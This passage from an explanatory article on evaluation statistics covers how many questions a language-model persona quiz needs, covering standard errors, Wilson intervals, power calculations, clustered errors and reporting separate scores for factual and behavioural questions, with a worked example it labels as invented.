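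The correction is mainly useful for comparing quizzes with different numbers of options. It doesn't change the order of models that took the same quiz. It also doesn't make them easier to tell apart, since it multiplies the differences between their scores and the margin of error by the same factor.

It also assumes that a model without the answer guesses at random, which is unlikely when some options are implausible or one matches how the model usually answers. The model's score without a persona is a more realistic baseline. If Llama had scored 0.40 without any persona, its corrected score would be (0.752 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.59. This correction is an inference, not an established method.

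### How many questions are enough?

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For independent questions with right or wrong answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. If the true rate is 0.8, the standard error is about 0.18 with five questions and 0.06 with fifty.

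The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. For four correct answers out of five, it runs from 0.45 to 1.15, although a score can't exceed 1. For five out of five, it has no width, which implies that the model could never make a mistake. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows with simulated data that such intervals are too narrow on small tests. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For independent questions, the paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which gives 0.38 to 0.96 for four out of five and 0.57 to 1 for five out of five.

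Comparing two models takes many more questions. Suppose their true rates are 0.80 and 0.75, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

That is roughly 1,100 independent questions per model. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference between their scores on each one, because some questions are hard for every model. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 550 questions are enough.

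Abdulhai and colleagues used 100 personas in open chat with five questions each, so they had at most 500 different questions. By the same formula, 500 independent questions with one answer each would be enough to reliably detect a gap of about seven percentage points between two separately tested models. The three small models' open-chat scores were within about four points of one another, though a question-by-question comparison might still have distinguished them.

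Kaplan's results suggest that adding questions is more worthwhile than making the judge more precise. The judge, a model that classified the answers, caused only 2–16% of the random variation in his comparisons, and most of the rest came from the tested models answering differently on different occasions. But more questions can't correct for a judge that consistently favours one model.

### Why repeated questions don't count as new ones

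If Alex answers five questions after each of 30 lines, the tester has 150 answers. If those answers were independent, the standard error at a score of 0.8 would be 0.03. But if he gets the same four questions right and the fifth wrong every time, the other 29 rounds add no information, and the standard error is still 0.18, as it was after the first round.

Miller divides the uncertainty in a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and the other from chance variation in the answers. Repeating each question reduces only the chance variation. In his example, where the chance of a correct answer ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, endless repetition would remove only two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error).

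Repetition does help if the tester only wants to know how the model performs on those five questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. A persona quiz is nearly always meant to measure accuracy on the wider set.

Rewording a question doesn't make it a new question either. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two kinds of behaviour and tested each question in six wordings, but he based the margins of error on the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts.

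Questions about the same persona may also succeed or fail together, for instance because the model drops the character altogether. The established remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each persona before squaring them:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

s_ic is the score on question i about persona c, and s̄ is the overall average. Suppose that ten personas answer five questions each. Six get all five right, and the others get four, three, two and one. The total is 40 out of 50, or 0.8. The personas differ from the average of four correct answers by +1 (six times), 0, −1, −2 and −3. The squares add up to 20, so the clustered standard error is √20 / 50, or 0.09. The simple formula gives 0.06. In effect, these 50 questions are worth only 20 independent ones.

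The difference can be larger in practice. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found clustered standard errors three times as large as simple ones. The Python library *evalci* (2026) performs these calculations, which all use decades-old methods. With only a few personas, though, clustered standard errors are still too small, and Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave reliable intervals.

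### One score for each type of question

A combined score can hide a change that affects only some of the questions. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of the behaviours shifted clearly. In *ContextEcho*, 22 of 23 models showed less drift across all 25 questions than on the five about their own coding.

A persona quiz is open to the same problem, because the model can keep copying facts from the description while its predictions about the character's behaviour change. Suppose that Alex's finished quiz has six factual and ten behavioural questions, with separate scoring for the unanswerable ones. Two of the four behavioural questions in the original table failed the checks, so at that rate the tester would have to write about twenty to end up with ten. These are invented results for one conversation:

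| Questions | Correct before the conversation | Correct after 30 of Alex's lines | 95% Wilson interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.61–1.00 |
| Behavioural | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.24–0.76 |
| Both | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 0.44–0.86 |

The separate scores show that the whole decline came from the behavioural questions. But even a fall from nine to five is weak evidence of drift. If only four answers changed, all from right to wrong, chance alone would make all four change in the same direction one time in eight. Alex's description is too short to supply many more questions, so for stronger evidence the tester would have to build similar quizzes for other characters.
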